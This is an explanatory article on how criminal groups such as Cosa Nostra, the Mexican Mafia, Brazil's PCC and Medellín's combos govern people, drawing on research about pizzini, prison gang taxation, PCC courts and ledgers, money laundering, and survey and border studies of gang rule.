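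Go-betweens protected the men at the top. A boss who wanted someone dead gave the order to underlings, so the evidence at the scene led to the underlings instead of him. Leeson and Rogers add in *Organizing Crime* that low-ranking members of a hierarchy know little beyond their own jobs, which limits what they can tell the police if arrested. In business, a mafia can act through people with respectable jobs. Merlino's account of Provenzano's network includes a prominent surgeon who was also a mafia boss, an officer of the state's own anti-mafia investigation department, and Michele Aiello, a health care and construction entrepreneur accused of laundering Cosa Nostra's money.

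### Provenzano's notes

Provenzano had been a fugitive since 1963, and ran Cosa Nostra for more than a decade without a telephone. He sent his orders on small typed notes, or *pizzini*. According to Merlino, Provenzano folded each note many times and sealed it with tape, leaving only the recipient's number visible. The numbers ran from 1, for Provenzano himself, to 168. For a time he also disguised some names with a simple cipher in which 5 stood for the letter A. Each note passed from one chosen messenger to another until it reached its recipient. According to *Cosa Nostra Dead Drops* (Schneier, 2015), Matteo Messina Denaro, another fugitive boss, had his notes hidden under rocks or in the soil for go-betweens to collect, and ordered recipients to destroy them after reading.

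The notes covered everything from protection money and quarrels between members to remedies for Provenzano's prostate trouble. The system was slow, but Merlino argues that this suited Provenzano, who governed by mediation, because he could put off a decision and choose when to announce it. He apologised for his spelling and closed with a blessing from the Bible. The replies were just as pious and very deferential, and men who almost never saw him continued to obey him.

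The couriers eventually led the police to Provenzano. On 11 April 2006, officers followed a parcel of clean laundry from his wife along a chain of helpers to a farmhouse outside Corleone, his home town. They saw a door open and an arm reach out for the parcel, according to Polizia di Stato's *Arrestato il boss della mafia Bernardo Provenzano*. Inside they found his typewriter and many notes. Mafias generally avoid written records because they can expose members, as Provenzano's did. Investigators worked out whom some of the numbers in his notes stood for and arrested several of those men. South China Morning Post's *Cracking mafia's secret code* reports that one of them, Tommaso Cannella, boss of the small town of Prizzi, was caught a year later with nine other mafiosi.

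### Security against efficiency

Criminologists call Provenzano's problem the trade-off between security and efficiency. If ten smugglers all know one another, any two can arrange a deal directly, but an informer can name the other nine. If they form a chain in which each knows only his neighbours, an informer can name two people at most. But a message from one end to the other then takes nine handovers, and any courier who fails or is followed can break the chain. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) analyses the same choice mathematically. Sharing information widely helps members cooperate but leaves them more exposed to the police, and the best compromise may be a hierarchy or separate cells, depending on the circumstances.

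The criminologist Carlo Morselli and his colleagues argued in 2007 that the balance between secrecy and communication depends on how soon a group has to act. A terrorist cell may prepare for years for one attack, so it can communicate rarely. Drug traffickers need regular income, so they have to talk to suppliers, drivers and buyers all the time. Not all traffickers strike the same balance, however. Manzi and Calderoni (2026) simulated trafficking networks in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* and found that different strategies led to quite different levels of resilience after arrests.

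Encrypted phones seemed to offer traffickers both speed and safety. More than 60,000 people used EncroChat, which sold handsets with a private messaging service. In 2020, French and Dutch investigators got into the system and read messages as users wrote them. They collected over 115 million conversations, or about 1,900 per user, according to Riehle's *Results of EncroChat Take-Down*. Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023) reports that by June 2023 the operation had led to 6,558 arrests worldwide, including 197 of people the police regarded as high-value targets, and to the seizure or freezing of close to 900 million euros. Courts had by then imposed 7,134 years of imprisonment.

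Many EncroChat users moved to a rival service, Sky ECC. Belgian, French and Dutch police broke into that too, and revealed in March 2021 that they had been reading its users' messages. The traffickers knew that phones were dangerous, but they could hardly ship drugs across several countries using hidden notes. They had also moved their secrets from many separate conversations into a single system, so the break-in at EncroChat exposed thousands of people who had never met. Following couriers had led police to one boss and his archive. The arrests don't show how much lasting damage the groups suffered, since other people may have taken over the trade.

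### What residents can tell the police

A gang that governs a neighbourhood can't keep secrets from the people who live there. They see who carries guns, where the drugs go and which house the boss sleeps in. Few will testify, because a witness has to appear in court and then go home to the same neighbourhood. An anonymous phone call is much safer, and the caller doesn't need proof to tell the police where to look.

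Rio de Janeiro has had such a tip line, Disque Denúncia, since the 1990s. In *Inside Criminalized Governance*, the political scientist Nicholas Barnes combines records of calls to the line with long fieldwork in Maré, a group of favelas divided between rival gangs. He argues that a gang under police pressure has reason to do more for residents, because it needs their silence, while the threat of a rival gang pushes it towards harsher control. Residents may therefore benefit simply from being able to report a gang.

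This power is limited. Somebody who reports a secret that only a few neighbours know may be easy to identify, and gangs kill suspected informers. Calling also does little good if the officer who takes the tip works for the gang, or if the police respond with a raid that endangers the whole street. Tips can come from rival gangs too, so the number of calls is an imperfect measure of what residents think of their rulers.

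Even so, the calls show that it is much harder to prove what these groups do than to know about it. The same was true in Sicily. *Mafia Emergence* (Schneider 2016) describes five banquets that Peter Schneider attended in the mid-1960s, which mafiosi held to celebrate a peace between some butchers and a meat wholesaler. By the last one there were about eighty guests, including a mayor, two priests and the veterinarian who inspected the livestock. People already suspected that such evenings helped mafiosi win the loyalty of politicians, police officers and professionals, but it took another three decades, and the testimony of mafiosi who had changed sides, to document it.

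## How does a prison gang such as the PCC rule people outside prison?

Unlike Bernardo Provenzano, who kept his power by avoiding capture, most of the PCC's top leaders are in prison, where the Brazilian state can search their cells or move them at any time. Yet dealers in towns hundreds of kilometres away sell drugs on the PCC's terms and accept its punishments, largely because they expect to be prisoners themselves one day.

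### Why prisoners form gangs

The political scientist David Skarbek points out in *Why We Have Prison Gangs* that California ran prisons for more than a hundred years without prison gangs. Prisoners lived by an unwritten code, and each man decided for himself whether to punish someone who broke it. That works where everyone knows who pays his debts and who informs to the guards, but in the 1950s and 1960s the prisons grew too large for prisoners to know this about each other. Stabbings, riots and killings increased, and prisoners formed the first gangs to protect themselves.

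A new prisoner today has almost no choice but to join one of several racial groupings, each under a powerful gang. The gang's representative on the yard tells him the rules, which may cover noise after bedtime, debts and the tax on drug sales. Guards still control the perimeter and break up riots, but they don't help prisoners collect drug debts.

If Skarbek is right, gangs should be weak where prisons are small or where officials govern them well. South Carolina's much smaller prison system has no gangs as dominant as California's, and women's prisons have none. In Scandinavia, where officials govern prisons closely, prisoners put little effort into policing one another, according to *The Puzzle of Global Prison Order*. A rival theory holds that street gangs carry on inside when their members go to prison. Skarbek thinks this theory fits the record badly, but he can't run an experiment to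 settle the question. California's prison population also became more diverse as it grew, so it is hard to tell how much each change mattered.

### A tax on people who expect to go to prison

A gang that controls a prison can tax people who are still free. The Mexican Mafia, or Eme, may have only 150 to 300 full members. Yet it taxes hundreds of Southern California street gangs, many of them larger than itself, at 10 to 30 per cent of their revenue, according to a summary of Skarbek's research in Legal Insurrection's *An Odd Case in Governance* (2011). Skarbek's *Governance and Prison Gangs* (2011) traces this power to the gang's control over inmates in the Los Angeles county jails, where local drug dealers expect to end up.

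Let *t* be the tax, *q* the chance that a dealer lands in a prison the gang controls, and *H* the harm that awaits him there if he hasn't paid. A dealer who weighs only the cost pays when

*t* < *q* × *H*

The Palermo shopkeeper made a similar calculation, but he had to guess whether the man threatening him could carry out the threat. The dealer has less doubt that the gang can punish him, because the police and the courts will send him to a prison where it holds power.

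Suppose the injury, fear and hardship of a year in prison are equivalent to a loss of 15,000 dollars for a dealer without the gang's protection and 5,000 dollars for a dealer with it. Falling out with the gang then does him 10,000 dollars of harm for each year of his sentence. If he has a one-in-five chance each year of receiving a two-year sentence, the harm over the whole sentence, *H*, is 20,000 dollars, and the gang can charge him up to 4,000 dollars a year.

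| Policy | Chance of prison | Sentence | Harm, in dollars | Largest tax, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 2 years | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Twice the arrests | 40% | 2 years | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Twice the sentence | 20% | 4 years | 40,000 | 8,000 |
| Both | 40% | 4 years | 40,000 | 16,000 |
| Twice the arrests, much shorter sentences | 40% | 6 months | 5,000 | 2,000 |

These figures are upper limits, because no dealer can pay more than he earns and a gang may charge less to keep dealers loyal. Even so, more arrests and longer sentences both make the gang's favour worth more. The last row shows that a government can arrest more people without helping the gang if it also shortens their sentences enough.

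The tax gives the gang a reason to look after the people who pay it. The economist Mancur Olson used the term "stationary bandit" for a ruler who taxes the same people year after year. Unlike a passing robber, who takes everything he can find, such a ruler earns more when those people produce more. So the Eme enforces deals between drug-dealing street gangs, protects their property and settles their disputes. In September 1993 its leaders called the region's Latino street gangs to mass meetings and announced a tax on drug profits and a ban on drive-by shootings, as Lessing (2016) recounts in *Counterproductive Punishment*.

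Prosecutions give some idea of how the system works day to day. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Racketeering Indictment Targets Mexican Mafia Control of Inmates and Drug Trafficking* describes 2018 charges that the Mexican Mafia, or Eme, took a third of all drugs others smuggled into the Los Angeles county jails. A lawyer allegedly carried messages between prisons, because guards are not allowed to listen to a prisoner's talks with his lawyer. Michael Lerma, an imprisoned member, extorted street gangs around Pomona. Prosecutors alleged that trusted women deposited the proceeds in his prison account. In June 2020, Lerma had three men kill another prisoner over unpaid drug debts. A judge sentenced all four to life in prison in March 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Pomona Gang Members and Mexican Mafia Associates Sentenced to Life*.

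### When a crackdown helps the gang

A gang often wants more than money. It may tell a dealer to attack someone, which makes his own arrest likelier. Lessing's model allows for this. Let *J* be the pain of prison without the gang's help, and *a* the number by which that help divides it. Let *q* now be the chance of prison for a dealer who refuses the gang's orders, and *r* the chance for one who obeys. Leaving aside anything the gang can do for him or to him on the street, the most it can charge is

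*t* = *q* × *J* − *r* × *J*/*a*

For the dealer facing two years, *J* is 30,000 dollars and *a* is 3. If he refuses to obey the gang, say he has a 20 per cent chance of prison, which gives an expected loss of 6,000 dollars. If he obeys, the chance is 40 per cent and the expected loss is 4,000 dollars. The gang can therefore charge him the difference, 2,000 dollars, on top of the risky work. If the police arrest more dealers of every kind, so that both chances rise by 20 points, the charge triples to 6,000 dollars. If only the chance for dealers who obey rises by 20 points, the charge falls to zero.

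A crackdown weakens this gang only if it increases the risk for dealers who obey the gang by more than three times as much as for dealers who refuse. Police who arrest anyone in a poor district who looks like a gang member will fall far short of that ratio. These arrests may also overcrowd the prisons, which makes life inside harsher and the gang's protection more valuable.

In Lessing's model, indiscriminate arrests strengthen a prison gang, which can do more to a dealer inside prison than outside it, and weaken a street gang, whose power lies mainly on the street. The same arrests may still reduce crime by making it less worthwhile for everyone, so a falling crime rate is poor evidence that a prison gang is losing power.

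The record in California, São Paulo and El Salvador is consistent with Lessing's explanation. In each, imprisonment rose over about two decades from roughly 100 people per 100,000 residents to more than 400, and prison gangs then showed new power on the streets. São Paulo's prison population grew eightfold between 1990 and 2012, and the reoffending rate was 70 per cent, so criminals there had good reason to expect to return to prison. In Nicaragua the police concentrated on the most violent groups, the prison population grew much less, and no such gang emerged. But Nicaragua also received fewer gang members deported from the United States. Lessing claims only that his explanation is plausible, because he mostly chose places where prison gangs were already visible. Officials elsewhere may be denying that they have prison gangs.

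### From bosses to committees

The PCC began as the kind of self-protection pact that Skarbek describes. In 1992 military police killed 111 prisoners while putting down a riot at Carandiru, a vast prison in the city of São Paulo. The following year, prisoners founded the PCC in Taubaté, a harsher prison outside the city. According to *The Evolution of the Most Lethal Criminal Organization in Brazil*, by the journalist Leonardo Coutinho (2019), the founders were eight men from the city of São Paulo, surrounded by inmates from elsewhere who found them arrogant. They formed a football team and wrote the letters PCC on their shirts in ballpoint pen. After a tournament that August, they murdered the most feared criminals in the prison and took over.

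Members paid monthly dues through their families, and the money bought legal help. The founders argued that inmates had brought the Carandiru massacre on themselves by fighting one another, and that prisoners needed an organisation strong enough to keep the peace. State officials denied that the PCC was a serious organisation, and one governor called it "a fiction". At the same time, they tried to break it up by moving its leaders to other prisons, which helped to spread the argument because the leaders recruited there. According to Coutinho, the PCC started riots to provoke more transfers. In February 2001 about 28,000 prisoners rebelled at once in 29 prisons. They chose a visiting day and took some 10,000 hostages.

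The PCC's founders ruled as bosses. One of them, later deposed, testified that nobody in his day had bothered with "consulting two, three, four, or twenty opinions". Marcos Camacho, the bank robber known as Marcola, said they had 80 or 90 prisoners killed every year, though he displaced them in 2002 and had obvious reasons to discredit them. *Legitimacy in Criminal Governance* (Lessing and Denyer Willis, 2019) reports that Marcola replaced the founders' pyramid with posts that members rotate through. Committees run the prisons, the streets, the branches in other states, and services such as lawyers. Each level has people in charge of money and discipline, a bookkeeper and a messenger, apparently without pay. A committee of imprisoned leaders, which the paper calls Central Management, makes the final decisions.

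Rotating posts make the PCC harder to disable, because an arrest leaves a vacancy that another member can fill. Marcola told investigators that sharing power had ended his leadership. That is hard to accept in full, because when the São Paulo government wanted the PCC to stop its attacks in May 2006, officials went to see him.

### How a PCC court works

A case begins with a complaint, usually to the member responsible for discipline in that area. The PCC also punishes people whose accusations fail. The accused gets a chance to prepare his defence. One member accused of an unauthorised killing, which the PCC may punish with death, was given time to collect evidence but used it to flee.

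Serious cases go to a hearing that members call a debate. A jury of imprisoned leaders listens to the victim, the accused, the witnesses and sometimes someone acting as defence counsel. If the parties are outside prison, the jurors hear them by conference call on smuggled mobile phones.

The punishment depends on the offence and the person's record. It may be a suspension of a few weeks, a ban on holding office, expulsion, a beating or death. Central Management has to approve an expulsion and sends the branch a written summary of the case. The bookkeeper then records the person's name and nickname, the offence, the place and date, any earlier punishments and the officials who took part in the decision.

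The ethnographer Gabriel Feltran followed one such trial in the outskirts of São Paulo. Neither the accused nor the drug business he had allegedly embezzled from belonged to the PCC. He defended himself bravely, but an earlier 30-day suspension counted against him, and the jury sentenced him to a beating. A relative told Feltran that the disgrace was worse than the beating, because the man could never work with criminals again.

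Residents who have no part in crime also take everyday disputes to these courts. A schoolteacher who never expects to be arrested has a *q* close to zero, so the threat of prison can't directly explain why she would use them. But the PCC members and dealers on her street do expect to be arrested, which gives them reason to obey the imprisoned leaders, and they are near enough to enforce a ruling against her neighbour.

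### Drugs on credit

Much of what researchers know about the PCC's bookkeeping comes from more than 500 computer files, including scans of a handwritten notebook. Police seized the files in 2012 when they arrested a PCC bookkeeper and a disciplinarian, and a state official later gave copies to Denyer Willis. Most of the files come from a single year and from the branch that covers most of São Paulo state outside the capital's metropolitan area. Some are music files, apparently added to hide the rest. Lessing and Denyer Willis have good reason to think the records are genuine, because the closing dates in the ledgers match the dates the files were last saved, and press reports and official records confirm many of the arrests the files mention.

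The branch supplied drugs on consignment, so dealers paid only after selling them. Over five months, it supplied about 500 dealers in 89 municipalities with some 550 kilograms of crack and 90 kilograms of powder cocaine. The typical lot of crack was half a kilogram. Dealers didn't have to be PCC members. No dealer had a monopoly in his town, and larger markets had more dealers.

This arrangement lets people with no savings start selling, but it also tempts them to keep the money. The branch bought crack at 6,500 reais a kilogram and charged dealers 8,500. If dealers never pay a share *d* of what they owe, its profit on each kilogram is

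8,500 × (1 − *d*) − 6,500

The branch breaks even when *d* reaches 23.5 per cent. Lessing and Denyer Willis estimate that the true share was between 14 and 27 per cent, with most of their estimates below the break-even point. At 14 per cent the branch would make 810 reais a kilogram, and at 27 per cent it would lose about 295. The range is wide because the bookkeepers were careless with sums, and their totals often disagree with the individual debts. They were meticulous, however, in keeping offenders' personal files.

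No owner collected the profits. After buying more drugs, the branch spent most of its money on vans and buses that took prisoners' families to distant prisons on visiting days. These cost about 85,000 reais a month, or 45,500 dollars at the time, compared with about 20,000 reais for phones, couriers and other business costs. The PCC also paid for funerals and once spent about 500 dollars on children's Easter eggs. Central Management approved a plan for "aid banks" to lend money and guns to members who had just left prison. Borrowers had to choose a weapon suited to the planned crime and could not, for example, request a machine gun to rob a car.

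These benefits help the PCC control its members, because a man who falls out with it may lose his protection in prison and his mother may lose her seat on the bus.

### Why mild punishment works

The PCC punished late payment on a fixed scale. A member's first suspension lasted 15 days, and the PCC expelled him if he still hadn't paid by the end. A second suspension lasted 90 days, with 15 more days to pay. A third meant automatic expulsion. The PCC suspended dealers who were not members for 20 days. Of the 203 punishments in the files, one was an execution and none of the others involved physical violence.

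The branch may have recorded other violence elsewhere, and the interior of the state may be calmer than the PCC's main drug markets around the capital. The PCC also did not tolerate unpaid debts indefinitely. In January 2012, Central Management announced that anyone with overdue debts after 20 February would be automatically suspended. At about the same time, roughly a third of the outstanding debt disappeared from the books, probably because the leaders had written it off.

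Violence might have brought in more money, at least for a while, but sending men to beat up debtors in 89 municipalities is expensive. The threat of a beating may also make honest dealers stop doing business with the PCC, since they can miss a payment when the police take their stock.

A suspension also works rather like a bad credit record. PCC officials can ask for a man's file, so a short suspension in one town may follow him to another. It damages his reputation because other criminals trust the procedure that led to it. They learn much more about whether a man cheated from the verdict of a jury that has heard witnesses and checked his past than from a punishment by a hot-tempered boss. The files therefore help with the problem Gambetta studied of how criminals can know whom to trust.

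The system saves effort because people report themselves. A PCC leader imprisoned in another state told Lessing that new arrivals volunteer their past punishments, since local leaders can check the central records and will trust them less if they lie. In one file, a man who had used a member's name on the street confessed when he reached prison. Expulsion also seems to have hurt people. Of 63 people the PCC expelled with unpaid debts, 27 had fled their home towns, though some may have feared something worse than expulsion.

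Scholars disagree about why people comply. The anthropologist Karina Biondi attributes the PCC's authority entirely to shared norms, while others emphasise fear. The files can't settle the matter, because even a gentle warning carries some threat when it comes from an organisation that controls the prisons. São Paulo's prisons are overcrowded and short of guards, and a prisoner who loses the PCC's protection there is in danger even if nobody beats him.

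Record-keeping has the same drawback for the PCC as it had for Provenzano. Prosecutors collected many PCC documents, probably including these files, during an investigation that led to more than 150 indictments in 2013 but few convictions.

### Committees against local bosses

The PCC modelled itself on the Comando Vermelho at first, and its founding statute declared an alliance with the older gang, but the two came to organise the drug trade very differently. A Comando Vermelho boss pays his dealers a wage or a commission, keeps the profits, and uses armed men to defend a local monopoly. The PCC claims a monopoly on violence in the places it rules, but not on selling drugs. Its ban on unauthorised killings contributed to São Paulo's fall in murders.

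The PCC and the Comando Vermelho also treat debtors differently. The sociologist Michel Misse found that the Comando Vermelho regarded non-payment as theft or fraud and publicly killed debtors at their first repeat offence. A leader of an allied gang admitted that his group had trouble keeping even a basic list of members, let alone a record of their punishments.

There are exceptions to this contrast. The PCC runs some drug-selling points directly in Greater São Paulo, and the Comando Vermelho sold on consignment in the 1990s. Bureaucracy also hasn't worked better everywhere. Rio's bosses have lost ground to police raids and to corrupt officers who prey on them, but the PCC's expansion has made enemies across Brazil. Its alliance with the Comando Vermelho collapsed in 2016, and the fighting that followed killed hundreds of people in prisons and on the streets. The Comando Vermelho has recovered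 partly by making loose alliances with local gangs, which may find an ally less threatening than a new branch of the PCC. Many of those gangs have still copied the PCC's rules and vocabulary.

### Cocaine, petrol and investment funds

The PCC has more than 30,000 members, not counting the many affiliates who deal under its rules without joining. It has cells in every Brazilian state and in at least five neighbouring countries.

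The PCC's leading traffickers now earn far more from exports than the dealers in the seized ledgers could have brought in. They buy cocaine in Bolivia and other producing countries and ship it to Europe through Latin America's largest port, Santos, on the São Paulo coast. Smugglers commonly break into a container of ordinary cargo, such as sugar or coffee, add bags of cocaine and fit a copy of the customs seal. Accomplices at the European port remove the bags before the cargo's owner opens the container.

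Profits this large are hard to spend without attracting attention. On 28 August 2025, police, prosecutors and tax officials raided about 350 people and companies across Brazil in an operation called Carbono Oculto ("hidden carbon"). According to the tax agency, about 1,000 petrol stations linked to the scheme had handled 52 billion reais in four years, and the network controlled at least 40 investment funds with assets of about 30 billion reais. Petrol stations suit launderers because they take in so much cash that false sales are easy to hide among real ones. Investigators alleged that the network also adulterated fuel and evaded tax on it.

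The next step was to move the money through fintechs, companies that offer payment accounts without being ordinary banks. A fintech may keep all its customers' money in one bank account. The bank then sees only the fintech's name, and an investigator following a payment loses track of whose money it was. *Entenda por que fintechs se tornaram 'duto do crime'* (Failla, 2026) describes how criminal organisations moved billions of reais this way. Investment funds could then buy companies and property, and if one fund owned another, the real owner was even harder to find.

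The first cases are now reaching the courts. In August 2026, prosecutors charged 16 people over a scheme that moved almost 3 billion reais through adulterated fuel, tax fraud and laundering for the PCC (Grandi, *MP denuncia 16 alvos da Carbono Oculto por lavar dinheiro do PCC*, 2026). Correio do Povo's *MP acusa 16 da Operação Carbono Oculto por lavagem do PCC* links the scheme to fintechs on Avenida Faria Lima, the centre of São Paulo's financial industry. In September, the federal police formally accused 13 more suspects of laundering and other crimes. These suspects include executives of funds, brokerages and fintechs (Veja São Paulo, *PF indicia 13 em investigação sobre infiltração do PCC no sistema financeiro*, 2026).

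Investigators also allege that the financial group Genial simulated loans to launder money for the PCC-linked scheme, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Genial simulava empréstimo para esquema ligado ao PCC, aponta Carbono Oculto* (2026). A sham loan lets a criminal borrow money that is secretly his own, so that he can explain where it came from. InfoMoney's *Como o PCC, nascido em SP, virou alvo de Donald Trump* (2026) reports that American prosecutors accuse the PCC of laundering money through several banks in the United States.

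The PCC may have interests in legal businesses well beyond fuel. A study by Brazil's intelligence agency and the Brazilian Forum on Public Security, a research organisation, found the gang in property, energy, public transport, health care and logging in São Paulo. Drugs remain its main source of income, according to Wicker's *Estudo da Abin aponta infiltração do PCC em imóveis e serviços* (2026). The study also found the gang in clinics and public contracts, according to Diário do Centro do Mundo's *Os novos braços do PCC para aumentar os lucros do tráfico* (2026).

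It is much harder to say how much of this wealth belongs to the PCC as an organisation. Its rules let members run their own businesses separately from the common funds, so a broker may launder a rich trafficker's money without dealing with a PCC committee. The threat of punishment in prison, which disciplines street dealers, doesn't explain the broker's cooperation. Until prosecutors charge him, he has little reason to expect to be sent to a prison that the PCC controls, and he can earn a good fee.

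## Do criminal groups govern because the state is absent?

São Paulo has one of the more capable state governments in Brazil, so the most common explanation of criminal rule doesn't easily account for the PCC. According to that explanation, people everywhere want somebody to stop thieves, settle quarrels and enforce bargains, and if the government doesn't do it, a gang will. This fits nineteenth-century Sicily and California's prisons well. It also implies a remedy, since a gang should have less to do if the government provides more order.

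Recent research in Latin America casts doubt on the idea that criminal groups govern because the state is absent, and on the idea that more state presence would displace them. Criminal groups there often govern in places where the state is fairly strong, and in Medellín they seem to have governed more on the streets closest to it.

### How many people live with criminal rule

Most earlier studies covered well-known cases such as Rio's favelas, so nobody knew how common criminal rule was. In *Criminal Governance in Latin America*, Uribe, Lessing and colleagues (2025) estimated its prevalence from the 2020 round of Latinobarómetro, an opinion survey of 1,000 to 1,200 people in each of 18 countries. Interviewers asked whether there were organised criminals, armed groups, drug traffickers or gangs "in your municipality or neighborhood". Anyone who said yes then chose from a list of what those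 groups did: control robberies and improve security, impose order, extort, use violence, or something else. The researchers counted either of the first two answers as governance.

Fourteen per cent of all respondents reported it. National figures ranged from 5 to 26 per cent, with Brazil the highest. Scaled to the countries' populations, this comes to between 77 and 101 million people. When the researchers reweighted the samples to match census data, the range fell to between 67 and 90 million. Even the lower figure is about one in nine Latin Americans. Criminal groups don't directly govern all of these people. A shopkeeper who knows that the local gang bans robbery would count even if the gang had never told her to do anything.

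The phrase "municipality or neighborhood" is the most likely source of exaggeration. Some respondents in quiet parts of large cities may have been thinking of a gang on the other side of town, and the Portuguese wording made this easier in Brazil. Uribe and colleagues doubt that this happened often. About 82 per cent of people in these countries live in cities, and almost every city has criminal groups somewhere, so if respondents had been answering for their whole city, far more than the estimated 52 to 58 per cent should have reported one. Some of the "armed groups" reported in Colombia and Venezuela may also have been rebels.

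Other errors would make the estimate too low. People who said there was no criminal group nearby were not asked about a group's activities. In El Salvador, interviewers needed the gangs' permission to enter some areas. In Central America and the Dominican Republic, no respondent chose more than one activity, apparently because people thought only one was allowed. So someone whose gang both banned theft and demanded money may have mentioned only the money, and up to 4 million people could have been left out of the estimate this way.

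In 2023 Invamer, a Colombian polling firm, asked more precise questions about respondents' own neighbourhoods. It found that 15 per cent of Colombians lived with criminal governance by a similar definition, against 9 per cent in Latinobarómetro's 2020 survey, and 14 per cent said they themselves had to obey a criminal group's rules. Invamer polled by phone and did so three years later, so part of the gap may be a real change. Still, the 2020 estimate is more likely too low than too high.

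### Where gangs and the state are both present

Uribe and his co-authors found no link between criminal rule and a country's average income. They estimated the rate of criminal rule at 11 per cent in both large and medium-sized urban areas, and 7 per cent in smaller towns and the countryside. If gangs governed because the state was absent, we would expect most criminal rule to be in poor countries and remote districts.

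Among people who had reported a criminal group, they then compared those whose local group governed with others in the same district whose local group didn't. People with a governing group had more confidence in the government, thought local authorities were more likely to listen to complaints, and were less likely to call the police corrupt. Their views of the state were close to the average respondent's, while people whose local criminals provided no order were less satisfied than average.

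Opinions can be a poor guide to what a government does, so the researchers also counted police stations and military bases per head, and in a second measure added schools, hospitals and post offices. Criminal governance was more common in districts with more of these facilities per head. The link was less certain when they left out Colombia and Venezuela, and in some versions of the analysis it was no longer statistically significant.

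This pattern has several possible explanations. A prosperous district may attract both police stations and a drug market worth guarding. A gang that governs may also attract the state, because nurses and teachers can work more safely where robbery is banned, and residents who are less afraid can press for better services. That explains clinics better than it explains police stations, which a gang presumably wants to keep away. Finally, pressure from the state may lead gangs to govern. Uribe and his co-authors find this last explanation the most convincing, but they accept that their data can't settle the matter.

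*Gobernanza criminal en América Latina* (Lessing, Uribe and colleagues, 2025), a policy note based on the survey, warns governments that simply expanding the state's presence can backfire. The survey is weak evidence for this because it shows only that criminal rule and state presence tend to occur together. The evidence from Medellín is stronger.

### The border of 1987

Medellín has about as many police officers per head as Los Angeles and a well-funded city government. It also has more than 350 *combos*, which occupy nearly every low- and middle-income neighbourhood. For *Gang rule* (2024), Blattman, Duncan and colleagues interviewed 140 members of 79 criminal groups there. In 2019 they also surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses, asking how often the state and the *combo* dealt with 17 kinds of trouble, such as street fights, thefts and unpaid debts. On a scale from 0 (never)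 to 1 (always), the state averaged 0.41 and the *combo* 0.34. In 31 per cent of neighbourhoods the *combo* was more responsive than the state. The state's absence is still part of the explanation, because city offices close at night and on Colombia's many public holidays, while the *combo* is always around.

Comparing streets near a police station with streets far from one wouldn't reliably show how gangs react to the state, because shops and drug buyers may also gather near police stations, and either could give a gang a reason to govern. The researchers instead used a change made in 1987, when the city council divided Medellín's six districts into 16. Each new district organised its own policing and its own offices for disputes and family problems.

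Two neighbouring blocks might both be 1,000 metres from the same police station when a new border is drawn between them. One block keeps that station, and the other now depends on one 1,400 metres away. The blocks are otherwise much alike, and residents of both can still cross the border to go to school or see a doctor. Over the following decades, the city's security budget grew from about 2 dollars per resident to more than 50, and the number of police per head at least doubled. The first block was therefore closer than the second to a fast-growing state.

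The researchers compared about 570 such pairs, all within 300 metres of a new border. The typical difference in distance was 400 metres. The *combo* did more on the block nearer the state, the opposite of what we would expect if gangs only filled gaps. Being 400 metres closer raised the *combo*'s score by almost 0.08, or 24 per cent of the average. The state's own score rose by about 11 per cent, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

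No one recorded which gangs were active on each block in 1987, so the study depends on the assumption that the council didn't draw its borders around gang territory. The paired blocks were similar in most of the ways the researchers could check, including residents' age and schooling. A more important limit is that many pairs lay inside a single *combo*'s territory, so the result is better evidence of where a gang concentrates its efforts than of why it governs at all.

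### What a gang gains from keeping order

Several *combo* leaders said they governed largely to protect their drug sales. A brawl or a robbery brings the police, who scare off buyers and may seize the drugs. One member said, "if nothing bad happens, the police don't squeeze us and let us work."

This could explain why a gang does more when the state comes closer. Suppose the share of its possible drug profits that a gang keeps equals its own effort at keeping order divided by the combined effort of the gang and the state. Blattman and colleagues use this formula as an example, and the figures below are invented. A gang that already puts in 2 units of effort is deciding whether to add a third, which would cost it 50 a week more than residents would pay for it.

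| State's effort | Share kept with 2 units | Share kept with 3 units | Weekly gain if drug profits could reach 1,000 | Weekly gain if they could reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 67% | 75% | 83 | 8 |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 17% | 23% | 64 | 6 |
| 40 | 5% | 7% | 22 | 2 |

With no state, a gang keeps all its profits anyway, so it gains nothing by providing more order. Once the police are a moderate threat, the gang with a rich drug market finds it worthwhile to provide the third unit of order. When the state is overwhelmingly strong, that extra effort is wasted. The gang with little to sell never finds the third unit worthwhile.

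The full model also allows for competition, since residents who can rely on the police will pay a gang less for the same service. Let *π* be the possible drug profits, *γ* the strength of that competition, and *λ* the amount by which a little more state presence raises the value of a little more gang order. As long as each extra unit of order protects less than the last, gang rule grows with state presence when

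*λ* × *π* > *γ*

If drug profits are zero, the left side is zero and the vacuum explanation holds, so gangs govern less when the state governs more. In the table's formula, *λ* turns negative once the state does more than the gang. Blattman and his co-authors suggest that criminal rule may therefore be worst in "semi-strong" states, which can threaten gangs but can't get rid of them. They call this idea speculative.

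The evidence for the drug motive is fairly good. The researchers used older features of the city, especially the distance to richer neighbourhoods, to predict how profitable drug selling would become in each area. Being 400 metres closer to the state raised the *combo*'s score by about 0.07 where the predicted profits were average, by about 0.15 where they were far above average, and hardly at all where they were far below. The timing also fits. Medellín had gangs in the 1980s and 1990s, but they began to govern only around the early 2000s, when they also began to build up a local drug market. In El Salvador, where there is almost no retail drug trade, gangs have provided little order and have made no effort to win residents over. But the city of Medellín has no records of where its police went, so the researchers couldn't check whether orderly streets received fewer police visits.

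Taxes explain less of the gangs' rule than one might expect. In the survey, 85 per cent of respondents said the *combo* charged protection fees in their neighbourhood, but only a quarter of businesses and a tenth of residents said they paid any. The typical payment was about $2 a week for a business and $1 for a household. Blocks closer to the state had more gang rule but no more people paying, although residents there were more likely to say the fees were too high. Some leaders said they kept fees low on purpose, and one member said his group avoided charging grocers who might report it to the police. Bus lines and delivery drivers from outside the neighbourhood paid heavily and got little in return, which is closer to plain extortion.

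Leaders also believed that governing made residents loyal, so that people would hide gang members during a raid and keep quiet afterwards. The survey gives little support to this. On blocks closer to the state, residents trusted the *combo* no more than their neighbours did, even though it governed those blocks more, and near the drug markets they trusted it less. The leaders may be wrong, or keeping order may offset some of the resentment that drug selling causes, in which case the gang would be even less popular if it stopped governing.

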